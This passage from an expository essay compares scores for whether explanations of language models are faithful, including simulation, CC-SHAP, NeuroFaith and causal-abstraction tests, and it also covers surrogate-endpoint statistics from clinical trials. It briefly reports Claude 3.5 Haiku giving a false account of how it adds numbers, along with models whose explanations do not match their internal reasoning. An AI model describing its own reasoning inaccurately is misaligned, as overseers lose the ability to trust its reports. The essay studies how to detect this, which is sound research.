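Li and colleagues used this score to grade explainers they had trained to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. On features held out from training, the explainer that was a copy of the target scored 45.1 on a scale where 100 is a perfect correlation. The reference labels, from the public database Neuronpedia, scored 43.3. For instance, one feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The reference label described it as technical terms about computational processes, and the trained explainer as phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts. A grader who only compared the explainer's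 answer with the label would have marked the better description as wrong, whereas simulation tests both descriptions against the feature itself.

Correlation ignores scale. If the real activations are 0, 0 and 8 and the simulated ones are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the correlation is 1, although the simulator predicted a rise of only 0.1. The score also can't distinguish between properties that always occur together in the test passages. The explanation "capital cities" scores as well as "city names" if the only cities in the passages are capitals, such as Tokyo and Paris.

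The more serious gap is that simulation hardly tests claims about how a feature affects the output, because the score depends on predicting which inputs activate the feature. Suppose someone changes the description to "city names, which the model uses to decide whether the user is travelling". The simulator would probably predict nearly the same activations, so the score would barely change even if the added claim were false.

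A low score is ambiguous too, because a weak simulator can misread a good description. Li and colleagues trained their simulator partly on labels from Neuronpedia, so it may do better with descriptions written in that style. They also found that features active on fewer than one token in 100,000 were hard to describe, because there are so few examples of them.

### Overlap in the input parts that matter

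Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, introduced CC-SHAP, a score for whether the same words in the prompt influenced both a language model's answer and its explanation of that answer. The score uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. A token's Shapley value is the average change in the model's support for an output when that token is added to a subset of the other tokens, with the rest masked.

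The appendix to *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) sets out the calculation. For a one-token answer, each input token's Shapley value becomes a contribution ratio, its share of the total contribution, with negative contributions keeping their sign. An explanation has many tokens, so the calculation produces a set of ratios for each of them and averages the sets. This gives one list of ratios for the prediction, C(P), and one for the explanation, C(E), and

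CC-SHAP = 1 − DIV(C(P) ‖ C(E))

where DIV is a measure of how far apart the two lists are. If DIV is the cosine distance, the score is simply the cosine similarity of the lists and runs from −1 to 1.

A simplified model and its target call for a similar comparison, since matching outputs don't guarantee matching reasons. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and found 34 that compared the outputs of the two models but only three that compared their reasons. The usual way to compare reasons is to rank the input features by importance in each model and count how many appear in both top-k lists:

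top-k overlap = average over inputs of (number of features in both top-k lists) ÷ k

The choice of k matters because, with ten features and k = 5, two random rankings share half their top five on average. Another method in the review finds the input changes that would reverse each model's decision and measures how similar those changes are.

Both scores can prefer a false explanation to a true one. Suppose a model reads the record of a 45-year-old woman with mild chest pain and a cholesterol level of 280, and answers that she doesn't have heart disease. Her age contributed most to the answer and her cholesterol least. Now compare two explanations:

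- False: "Her age, 45, made no difference. I went by her chest pain, which is mild."
- True: "I went mostly by her age, then by her chest pain. I gave little weight to her cholesterol, although 280 is high."

The contribution ratios might look like this.

| | Age | Chest pain | Cholesterol | CC-SHAP (cosine) | Top-two overlap with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | | |
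| False explanation | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 2 of 2 |
| True explanation | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 of 2 |

For the false explanation, the sum of the products is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.43. The lengths of the two lists are 0.678 and 0.648, so the cosine is 0.43 ÷ (0.678 × 0.648) = 0.98. The model has to read the patient's age to write that her age made no difference, so the age contributes heavily to that statement. The true explanation scores worse because half its attribution falls on something the model mostly ignored. The ratios are invented, but the problem is general, because attribution measures which words an explanation draws on and not what it says about them.

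Parcalabescu and Frank say their score measures self-consistency, which they consider necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answers and its explanations by different internal processes that happen to look consistent from outside. The true explanation in the example suggests that similar contributions may not be strictly necessary either. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that earlier tests of written explanations, including the word-insertion test, measure self-consistency too.

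Parcalabescu and Frank ran the tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the results differed widely between tests. CC-SHAP agreed most with the word-insertion test. Chat models were more self-consistent than the base models they came from, but the experiments didn't settle whether self-consistency is related to model size. Parcalabescu and Frank had no independent record of the models' reasoning, so when two tests disagreed, they couldn't tell which was closer to measuring faithfulness.

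Top-k overlap discards even more information because it ignores the order of features within the top k and the direction of each effect. A simplified model that treats age as raising the risk can therefore match a target that treats it as lowering the risk. Dembinsky and colleagues also relay a warning that two explanation methods checked against each other may share biases. The same concern applies here because the comparison usually applies one attribution method to both models, and that method's errors may inflate the overlap.

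### Concepts that an explanation names

The score in Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, starts from what the explanation says. A language model extracts the concepts that the explanation presents as reasons for the answer, and an interpretability method looks for each concept in the target model's internals. NeuroFaith, as they call the score, is the share of concepts that pass:

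F = (named concepts that pass the test) ÷ (all named concepts)

Depending on the version of the score, a concept passes if it can be read from the target's activations or if removing it affects the answer.

Bhan and colleagues used the first version on two-step questions, such as "What is the country of origin of the director of *Persona*?" The answer is Sweden, and the intermediate step is Ingmar Bergman. After the target model answers and explains itself, a second model, Qwen3-32B, extracts the intermediate name from the explanation. The researchers then take the target's activations at the last token of "Persona" from seven fairly early layers and insert each into a prompt that asks the target what the activation represents. The explanation scores 1 if the extracted name appears in any reply and 0 otherwise.

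When Gemma-2-27B answered correctly, 68.8 percent of its explanations passed. In a further 15.3 percent of cases, the explanation gave the correct intermediate name but the readings didn't contain it. Bhan and colleagues call this an "explainer parrot", meaning that the model produced the expected explanation without the corresponding reasoning. The model may instead have represented the name at a different token or layer, or in a form the method couldn't decode. In 3.1 percent of cases, the correct name appeared in the activations but the explanation gave a different name.

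The NeuroFaith paper gives an example of why scoring internal agreement might catch errors that attribution overlap misses. Asked for the father of Carol Chomsky's spouse, a model correctly answered William Chomsky, but its explanation named Morris Halle as the spouse, while its activations pointed to Noam Chomsky. NeuroFaith gives this explanation a zero, but an attribution score would probably be high because the words "father", "spouse" and "Chomsky" would matter for both the answer and the explanation.

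The second version intervenes on the model. Bhan and colleagues apply it to classifying news articles and legal clauses, using prepared lists of concepts such as "financial markets" and "notice periods". For each concept, they subtract the average activation on texts without it from the average on texts with it to get a direction. They then remove a growing fraction of that direction from the model's activations, from 0 to 1, and fit a straight line to the resulting probabilities of the model's original answer. The slope is the concept's importance, and it counts as zero if it isn't statistically significant.

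If a concept supports the answer, removing it should make the answer less likely, which gives a negative slope. But the published formula passes a concept only if its importance is positive, so taken literally, it passes concepts whose removal makes the answer more likely. This may only be a notation error, but the results are hard to rely on without checking the code. On correctly classified news articles, the reported scores were 54.6 percent for Gemma-2-2B, 96.0 percent for Gemma-2-9B and 74.0 percent for Gemma-2-27B, so they don't rise steadily with model size.

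Both versions ignore omissions, because the formula counts only the concepts an explanation names. The false explanation of the heart disease answer attributes the answer only to chest pain. If chest pain did affect the answer, the explanation scores 100 percent, even though it denies the influence of the most important factor. An explanation that names one correct concept can therefore score higher than one that names five and gets one wrong. The score also tests only concepts, not the relations between them, so "Bergman starred in *Persona*" would score as well as "Bergman directed *Persona*".

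The first version, like a probe, can't show that the model used the name. The second avoids this problem, but it works only for concepts that are on the prepared list and that a linear probe can detect reasonably well in at least one layer.

Bhan and colleagues also trained linear probes on the model's activations at the end of an explanation to predict whether it would pass NeuroFaith's test. The probes' F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 61.1 to 74.5 percent. On the two-step questions, pushing the Gemma models' activations in the "faithful" direction while they wrote their explanations turned between 8.7 and 11.1 percent of failing explanations into passing ones. The researchers used NeuroFaith both to find the direction and to score the results, so the experiment doesn't show that the explanations would have improved on an independent test of faithfulness.

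### What each score requires

Dembinsky and colleagues classify evaluation methods partly by how much they interfere with the model. The least intrusive methods read only the explanation, followed by those that observe the model, those that alter its input, and those that alter the model itself. Most of the scores above only observe the model or alter its input. Only the concept-removal version of NeuroFaith changes the target model's activations while the model computes its answer, and none of the scores uses interchange interventions.

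The number of model runs needed varies widely. Exact Shapley values would require one run for every possible subset of the input tokens, or about 10³⁰ runs for a 100-token prompt. Parcalabescu and Frank instead sample 2n + 1 subsets for a prompt of n tokens, or 201 subsets for the same prompt.

| Score | What it compares | Intervention on the target model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine after a projection | Activations of the explainer and the target on the same text | None | Low once someone has fitted a projection for each layer |
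| Linear CKA | How the two networks' activations vary across a set of inputs | None | Low: one run of each network per input |
| FVE | An activation and its reconstruction from the explanation | None | High to train the NLA, then low per explanation |
| Simulation score | A feature's real activations and those predicted from its description | None | Moderate: a simulator has to read every test passage for every description |
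| CC-SHAP | Importance of each input token for the answer and for the explanation | Masks parts of the input but leaves the internals alone | High: hundreds of masked inputs for each explanation |
| Top-k overlap | Most important input features in the target and in a simplified model | Depends on the attribution method; Shapley values require masked inputs | Moderate to high, mostly for the target |
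| NeuroFaith, by reading | Concepts named in the explanation and concepts decoded from activations | None while the target answers | Moderate: one extraction and about 14 readings per two-step question |
| NeuroFaith, by removal | Concepts named in the explanation and the effect of removing them | Removes each concept from the activations | High: labelled texts for every concept, then 11 runs per concept and input |

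## When agreement holds under intervention

Causal abstraction is a stricter way to score agreement. The researcher writes the explanation as a small algorithm, maps each of its variables to a part of the target model, makes the same change in both, and checks whether their outputs still agree.

Some explanations need little rewriting to become algorithms. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it computes 36+59 already describes an algorithm with the carry as one of its variables. If a model works this way, replacing its carry with the carry from a different sum should sometimes change the tens digit of its answer by one.

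### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method using a network that adds three single-digit numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes an intermediate value, S = x + y, holds it at a particular location, L, and then adds z.

In one example, the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). The algorithm normally returns 6 for the base. On the source, S is 4 + 5 = 9, and using that value in the base calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then makes the same change in the network by running it on (4, 5, 6), copying the activation at L, and running it on (1, 2, 3) with the copied activation replacing the original. If L plays the role of S, the network will output 12.

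One match isn't enough to establish what L holds. If L held y + z instead, the network would compute 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. Changing the source to (4, 5, 9) distinguishes the two hypotheses.

| What L contributes to the output | After a swap from (4, 5, 6) | After a swap from (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| y + z | 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 | 1 + 5 + 9 = 15 |
| x only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
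| Nothing | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output) ÷ (swaps tested)

A small network that takes three digits as input has 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source, so researchers can test every pair. A language model has too many possible pairs to test, so researchers have to sample them.

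A network can answer every input correctly and still fail some swaps. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that is correct on all four of its possible inputs. The algorithm it is compared with has two intermediate variables, which makes 32 possible swaps, and the network's output differs from the algorithm's on six of them. Its IIA is therefore 26 ÷ 32, or 81.25 percent.

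Agreement under swapping comes closer to certifying an explanation than correlation does. Suppose L contained a perfect copy of x + y that no later part of the network used. A probe would read the sum from L without error, but swapping L would leave the output at 6. Similarity and reconstruction scores have the same weakness as the probe, because they compare signals without changing anything that the model goes on to use. A swap does change L, and the algorithm determines in advance what the output should then be.

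IIA can therefore measure part of the true endpoint directly when the claim is a causal one about the model's internals. Researchers often use it that way. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it as the metric of faithfulness, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes a high score to mean that the model faithfully implements the hypothesis.

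### What a perfect score establishes

If the outputs match for every pair, Geiger and colleagues conclude that each intervention on S has an equivalent intervention on L. This conclusion depends on which interventions and inputs the researcher tested. An interchange intervention inserts only values that some real input produces, so a perfect score doesn't show what would happen if someone set L to any other value. It also doesn't show that the network would add numbers larger than those tested in the same way. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) makes this dependence explicit by evaluating an abstraction over a stated set of interventions and environments.

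A network can also get a perfect score for an algorithm whose steps it doesn't follow. Suppose the network keeps x, y and z in three separate entries and adds them all in its last step. Swapping the first two entries together gives an IIA of 100 percent for the algorithm that starts with x + y, and swapping the last two together gives the same score for the algorithm that starts with y + z. Yet the network never computes either sum before the last step. The tests show that each pair of entries affects the output only through its sum, but they don't show when the addition happens.

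Few real networks match an algorithm perfectly, so a claim of faithfulness also needs a tolerance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. The explanation must predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and the interventions must put the model in states that its training prepared it for. The second condition matters for swaps, because combining parts of two activations can produce a vector that no real input would produce.

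Even a perfect match may be useless as an explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself.

### When the map does the computation

So far, L has been a location that the researcher could point to, but in trained networks it is rarely so easy to locate. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't find groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithm's intermediate variables, but they found a match after rotating the activations, which means describing them with new axes that mix the original entries.

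The researchers found the rotation using distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The network's weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts the rotation until swapping the chosen coordinates makes the network give the algorithm's answers. This produces an alignment map. According to *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), an algorithm can be called faithful only relative to a particular alignment. The search trains the map on the same kind of agreement that researchers later report as evidence.

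The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction, researchers can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer gives each input a different activation.
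- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The addition example shows roughly why this works. Because every input has its own activation, a sufficiently flexible map can recover the source's sum, 9, and the base's third number, 3. It can then turn these into an activation that makes the network output 12, perhaps one very close to the activation for (0, 3, 9). The network's output then agrees with the algorithm's even though the map did the addition.

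Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations matched the algorithm much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. A flexible non-linear map scored close to 100 percent in every layer. A similar map scored over 80 percent on an untrained network with random weights. The task has only two possible answers, so guessing would get about half of them right.

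Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. They found non-linear maps with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 percent for randomly initialised Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently complex map achieved near-perfect agreement throughout training.

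Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already raised this problem in philosophy, arguing that simple accounts of computation would let almost any physical system count as running almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard respond by defining implementation relative to a class of allowed translations, which makes the assumption explicit but leaves open which class to allow. If the class is too narrow, the analysis can miss variables that the network uses, and if it is too broad, the analysis can find variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They offer no general solution, but advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe that the model encodes the relevant features linearly.

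The objection has limits in practice. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a reasonable number of examples. On the task with two pairs of objects, an algorithm that copied the first object stayed near 50 percent even with the non-linear map, probably because the map was too small. On the sentence task, maps failed on names that weren't in the training data but worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test wouldn't have exposed the problem.

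IIA is therefore good evidence only when the map is too limited to do the computation itself. Otherwise it is another surrogate endpoint, and someone still has to show that it predicts faithfulness. One check is to run the same search on a randomly initialised copy of the network. If the score is still high, the map is probably doing the computation. In Sutter and colleagues' language-model experiments, linear maps approached perfect agreement only after the model was fully trained, which is encouraging. But the maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so even linear maps may have learned some of the task.

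Restricted searches can fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes using a learned rotation to search for a carry variable in two versions of a model doing four-digit arithmetic. On held-out problems, swapping the supposed carry produced the predicted answer only 1.6 percent of the time in one version and 12.5 percent in the other. This doesn't prove that the models have no carry variable, since a rotation could miss it. But a high score would be weak evidence for one if low scores were impossible.

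### Misleading directions

A rotation can't act as a lookup table for answers the way an unrestricted map can. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that searching for the right direction in activation space can still create a misleading match.

They illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

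hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second would affect the output but is zero for every input. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping only the component along the direction that mixes the first two units equally changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The difference in the first unit between the two inputs has made the second unit nonzero, so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the third unit instead would give the same output, and this holds for every pair of inputs.

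Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on a similar task with two names. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names in a component that earlier work had found to contribute little. Swapping along this direction removed 46.7 percent of the model's preference for the correct name, although swapping the whole component slightly increased that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that was disconnected from the output, the effect fell to 13.5 percent. By contrast, a direction in the residual stream had an effect of 140.7 percent, enough to reverse the model's preference on average, and its effect was still 127.5 percent after the same removal.

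Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, disagree with this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they consider these effects to be facts about the geometry of the network. They found that the check would reject the third unit of the toy network, which everyone accepts as the one carrying the signal. Removing the disconnected part of its direction left only 20 percent of the effect, so a swap from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5.

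Wu and colleagues also pointed out that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that several components may share a signal, so a component that removes half the preference still matters. In a second experiment, on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues replied that such a direction would probably not work for other facts, and that researchers should fit directions on many examples and test them on others.

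The reply succeeds against the GPT-2 example, since nobody using IIA would have accepted a score of 4.2 percent. It doesn't remove the general worry, because the toy network shows that a perfect score can come from a combination of units that looks nothing like the intended pathway. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in such a simple network, the distinction depends on the choice of axes. The debate lacked a case in which a real model had a high score and there was good reason to think the match was false.

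### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe such cases in *Parasite Features*. They began with a rule that no competent English model should follow, which is to use a singular verb after a man and a plural verb after a woman, as in "The woman next to the counter are". In Pythia-1B, one direction separates masculine from feminine subjects, and another influences whether the next verb is singular or plural. They joined the two with a learned map, so that swapping the supposed gender variable changed the verb as the rule predicts. They call a false variable of this kind a parasite feature.

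The map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, since it rotated the activation and then applied an invertible linear transformation to two of the resulting coordinates. Rotations alone had some effect but couldn't match the rule consistently. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can create a parasite feature whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output, even if the two are unrelated. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

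Their second case is the carry in schoolbook addition. Llama-3.1-8B solves two-digit sums with over 99 percent accuracy, and a standard benchmark for interpretability methods treats the carry as a plausible variable inside the model. Swapping the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Using the slightly extended map, the researchers found a variable that behaved this way with high accuracy, but when they deleted the two dimensions that contained it, the model's accuracy on sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent.

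Models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use the variable. The model may also handle the carry somewhere else. Still, an auditor who relied on IIA alone would have confirmed a textbook account of addition based on a variable the model hardly seems to need. Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, even with linear maps.

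A map must therefore be limited enough that it can neither do the computation itself nor connect unrelated parts of the network. Linearity doesn't guarantee this, so a high score needs support from other checks, such as deleting the variable or testing on different kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues also compared the direction that separated the inputs with the direction that steered the output. The two could line up for the ordinary rule that singular subjects take singular verbs, but they were at right angles in the parasitic cases.

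In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study how much freedom a map can have without changing what the variables mean. They consider activations divided into blocks of coordinates, each standing for one concept. They prove that reversible changes within a block are harmless, as is moving coordinates to new positions while keeping track of their blocks. Any other change breaks at least one possible abstraction. For example, suppose two concepts are binary variables, a and b, and someone replaces a with a coordinate that is 1 when a and b differ. No value of the new coordinate means "a is 0", because its value when a is 0 depends on b. The theorem helps researchers carry a match over to new coordinates, but it assumes that the original match was correct.

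Madsen and colleagues avoid the search by building the variables into the model. Their language model, Steerling-8B, has a layer of labelled concepts just before its output, and each concept adds a known amount to the score of each possible next token. The effect of changing a concept at that layer can therefore be predicted exactly, without fitting an alignment map. The labels can still be incomplete. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" also contains information about gender, so its label is misleading even though its effects are predictable.

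## What clinical trials require of a surrogate

*Preliminary report* (1989) describes the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which provided the evidence that drugs can suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack and still increase deaths. The investigators recruited patients who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms, and first checked whether one of three drugs would suppress the beats. By March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients and, for 75 percent of them, found a drug that worked. For the main comparison, they randomly assigned only these patients to either that drug or a placebo. Every patient assigned to a drug had therefore already shown the hoped-for change in the surrogate.

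After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The investigators stopped testing both drugs. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on the placebo (Journal Watch, 1991).

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
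| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart-related causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

This is about one extra death for every 21 patients who took a drug. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, the cause of death that the drugs were supposed to prevent. The two groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems, so measuring only those events and the extra beats would not have revealed the harm. The investigators couldn't explain why the drugs were so harmful.

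*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, objects that doctors applied the CAST result to people with quite different heart conditions, although the trial enrolled only patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. Evidence for or against a surrogate comes from particular patients and drugs, and may not apply to others.

### Prentice's definition

*Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a stricter definition of "surrogate". Other statisticians had asked for a strong correlation with the true endpoint, or a clear statistical relationship plus a biological reason for it. Prentice required that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint.

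Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, put this into symbols. Z is the treatment (0 for the control group, 1 for the new drug), S is the surrogate and T is the true endpoint. The distribution of S among all patients is f(S), and f(S | Z) is its distribution within one treatment group. Prentice's definition is then

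f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T)

In words, the drug leaves the surrogate unchanged exactly when it leaves the true endpoint unchanged. Checking this directly would take a large number of trials, so researchers use four criteria that they can examine in one:

1. f(S | Z) ≠ f(S). The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. f(T | Z) ≠ f(T). The treatment affects the true endpoint.
3. f(T | S) ≠ f(T). The surrogate carries information about the true endpoint.
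4. f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S). Once we know the surrogate, the treatment tells us nothing more about the true endpoint.

Extra heartbeats meet the first three criteria because the drugs suppressed them, the drugs changed the death rate, and patients with more extra beats are more likely to die. They fail the fourth because patients taking the drugs died more often, when they should have died less often if the drugs had affected survival only by suppressing the beats.

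The fourth criterion is hard to meet even in favourable cases. Prentice considered trials of breast cancer screening, which take many years if researchers wait for deaths. They might instead count "advanced" cancers, for example tumours at least two centimetres across that have begun to spread. To meet the criterion, women with an advanced cancer would need to have the same risk of dying from breast cancer whether or not they attended screening, and so would women without one. For women without an advanced cancer, the definition must be broad enough to exclude only cancers that carry very little risk. For women with one, it must be strict enough that earlier detection no longer makes a difference. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

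Under this definition, a measurement is a surrogate only for a specific outcome and a specific set of treatments. Prentice suggested that blood pressure might stand in for coronary heart disease in a trial comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not in one comparing cholesterol drugs, which work by a different mechanism. He was fairly pessimistic about how many surrogates would qualify. In the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, the treated group ended up with better blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol than the control group, but the trial did not find the expected difference in deaths from coronary heart disease.

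The criteria have statistical problems as well. To satisfy the second criterion, a trial must show an effect on the true endpoint, and a trial that has done so no longer needs the surrogate. The fourth criterion requires researchers to show that no effect remains after they account for the surrogate, but failing to detect an effect doesn't prove that there is none. Buyse and colleagues also note that the criteria are equivalent to Prentice's definition only when both endpoints are binary, such as alive or dead. They advise against treating the criteria as strict requirements, though they think the fourth captures the essential idea.

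### The proportion explained

In 1992, Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed estimating how much of the treatment's effect goes through the surrogate, instead of testing whether all of it does. The researcher estimates β, the effect of the treatment on the true endpoint, and βₛ, the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate.

proportion explained = 1 − βₛ ÷ β

If adjusting for the surrogate removes the whole effect, the result is 1. If the adjustment changes nothing, the result is 0.

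The estimated proportion explained can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Buyse and colleagues calculated it for two large trials in advanced ovarian cancer, which compared a two-drug treatment with the same treatment plus a third drug, adriamycin. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed and the true endpoint was survival time, both on a logarithmic scale. Adding adriamycin had an effect of 0.149 on survival, which became −0.051 after adjustment for progression. The proportion explained was therefore 1 + 0.051 ÷ 0.149 = 1.34, or 134 percent. In a trial of a treatment for macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys central vision, the estimate was 0.61, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.19 to 1.41, so the surrogate could capture all of the effect or none of it.

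Dividing by β makes the estimate unstable when the treatment has little effect on the true endpoint. If β in the ovarian cancer trials had been one standard error lower, at 0.064, and the adjusted effect had stayed the same, the proportion explained would have been 1.80.

A larger sample would narrow the interval around the proportion explained, but it wouldn't fix the flaw in its formula. *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials* (Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues, 2002) showed that the proportion explained mixes three things: how closely the two endpoints agree among patients on the same treatment, the relative size of the treatment's effects on the two endpoints, and how much each endpoint varies between patients. The third has no bearing on how good the surrogate is.

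The fourth criterion can fail even when a patient's treatment and surrogate value together predict the true endpoint perfectly. Suppose that a drug raises both endpoints by 1 point on average, and that within each group, each additional point on the surrogate goes with exactly 2 more points on the true endpoint. If both averages are zero in the control group, then T = 2S − Z. Here βₛ is −1 and β is 1, so the proportion explained is 2. If each point on the surrogate went with half a point on the true endpoint instead, then T = 0.5S + 0.5Z, and the proportion explained would be 0.5. The criterion fails in both cases because the true endpoint still depends on the treatment after we know the surrogate.

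### Comparing effects across trials

A single trial, however many patients it enrols, provides only one estimate of a drug's effect on the surrogate and one of its effect on the true endpoint. In the ovarian cancer trials, which Buyse and colleagues analysed together, the effects were 0.228 on progression and 0.149 on survival, a ratio of 0.65. One could use this ratio to predict the effect on survival from the effect on progression in the next trial, but only by assuming that the ratio stays the same, and testing that assumption requires more trials.

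Buyse and colleagues therefore proposed a model with two stages. In the first, the researcher estimates the treatment's effects within each trial, i:

S = mᵢ + αᵢZ + e

T = nᵢ + βᵢZ + u

Here mᵢ and nᵢ are the average values in the control group, and αᵢ and βᵢ are the treatment's effects on the surrogate and the true endpoint. The last terms, e and u, show how far an individual patient is from the average for their treatment group. Individual-level surrogacy depends on whether these two departures go together:

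individual-level R² = corr(e, u)²

In the ovarian cancer trials the correlation was 0.944, which gives an R² of 0.89. A patient whose cancer took unusually long to progress also tended to live unusually long, whichever treatment they received.

In the second stage, each trial becomes one data point, and the researcher asks how well the effects on the surrogate predict the effects on the true endpoint:

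trial-level R² = corr(αᵢ, βᵢ)²

This is the simpler version, and the full model also predicts from mᵢ, the control group's average on the surrogate. An R² of 1 would mean the effect on the surrogate determines the effect on the true endpoint exactly, and an R² of 0 would mean it doesn't help predict it at all. Both numbers stay between 0 and 1, unlike the proportion explained, and neither determines the other.

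Fitting the model requires many trials. The complete ovarian cancer dataset had only four, so Buyse and colleagues treated most of the treatment centres as if they were separate trials, giving 50 units of 2 to 274 patients each. The choice of unit can greatly affect the result. In *The meta-analytic framework for the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008) analysed five schizophrenia trials in which a 30-item symptom scale was the surrogate for a doctor's overall impression of improvement. A standard version of the analysis gave a trial-level R² of 0.96 with one data point per trial, but 0.59 with one for each of the 176 investigators who treated patients. A line through only five points can easily appear to fit better than it should, but the second analysis had problems too, because many of the investigators treated so few patients.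 Some of the more elaborate models gave values above 0.98, but a diagnostic check showed that those results were unreliable.

### How large an effect a trial needs to see

A high trial-level R² doesn't tell a researcher what to conclude from a new trial. For that, they need to predict the drug's effect on the true endpoint and say how uncertain the prediction is. Molenberghs and colleagues divide the uncertainty into three parts. The new trial measures the effect on the surrogate imperfectly, the earlier trials provide only an estimate of how the two effects are related, and the relationship itself isn't exact. The last part equals

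(1 − trial-level R²) × variance of the effects on the true endpoint

and would remain even if every trial had an unlimited number of patients.

The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which one can confidently predict some benefit on the true endpoint. Suppose that in earlier trials, each point by which a drug lowered a blood marker went with 2 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, and that predictions have a standard deviation of 5 deaths per 1,000. For a drug that lowers the marker by 3 points, the best guess is 6 deaths prevented, but the 95 percent prediction interval runs from 3.8 additional deaths to 15.8 deaths prevented. The lower limit reaches zero when

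2 × effect on the marker − 1.96 × 5 = 0

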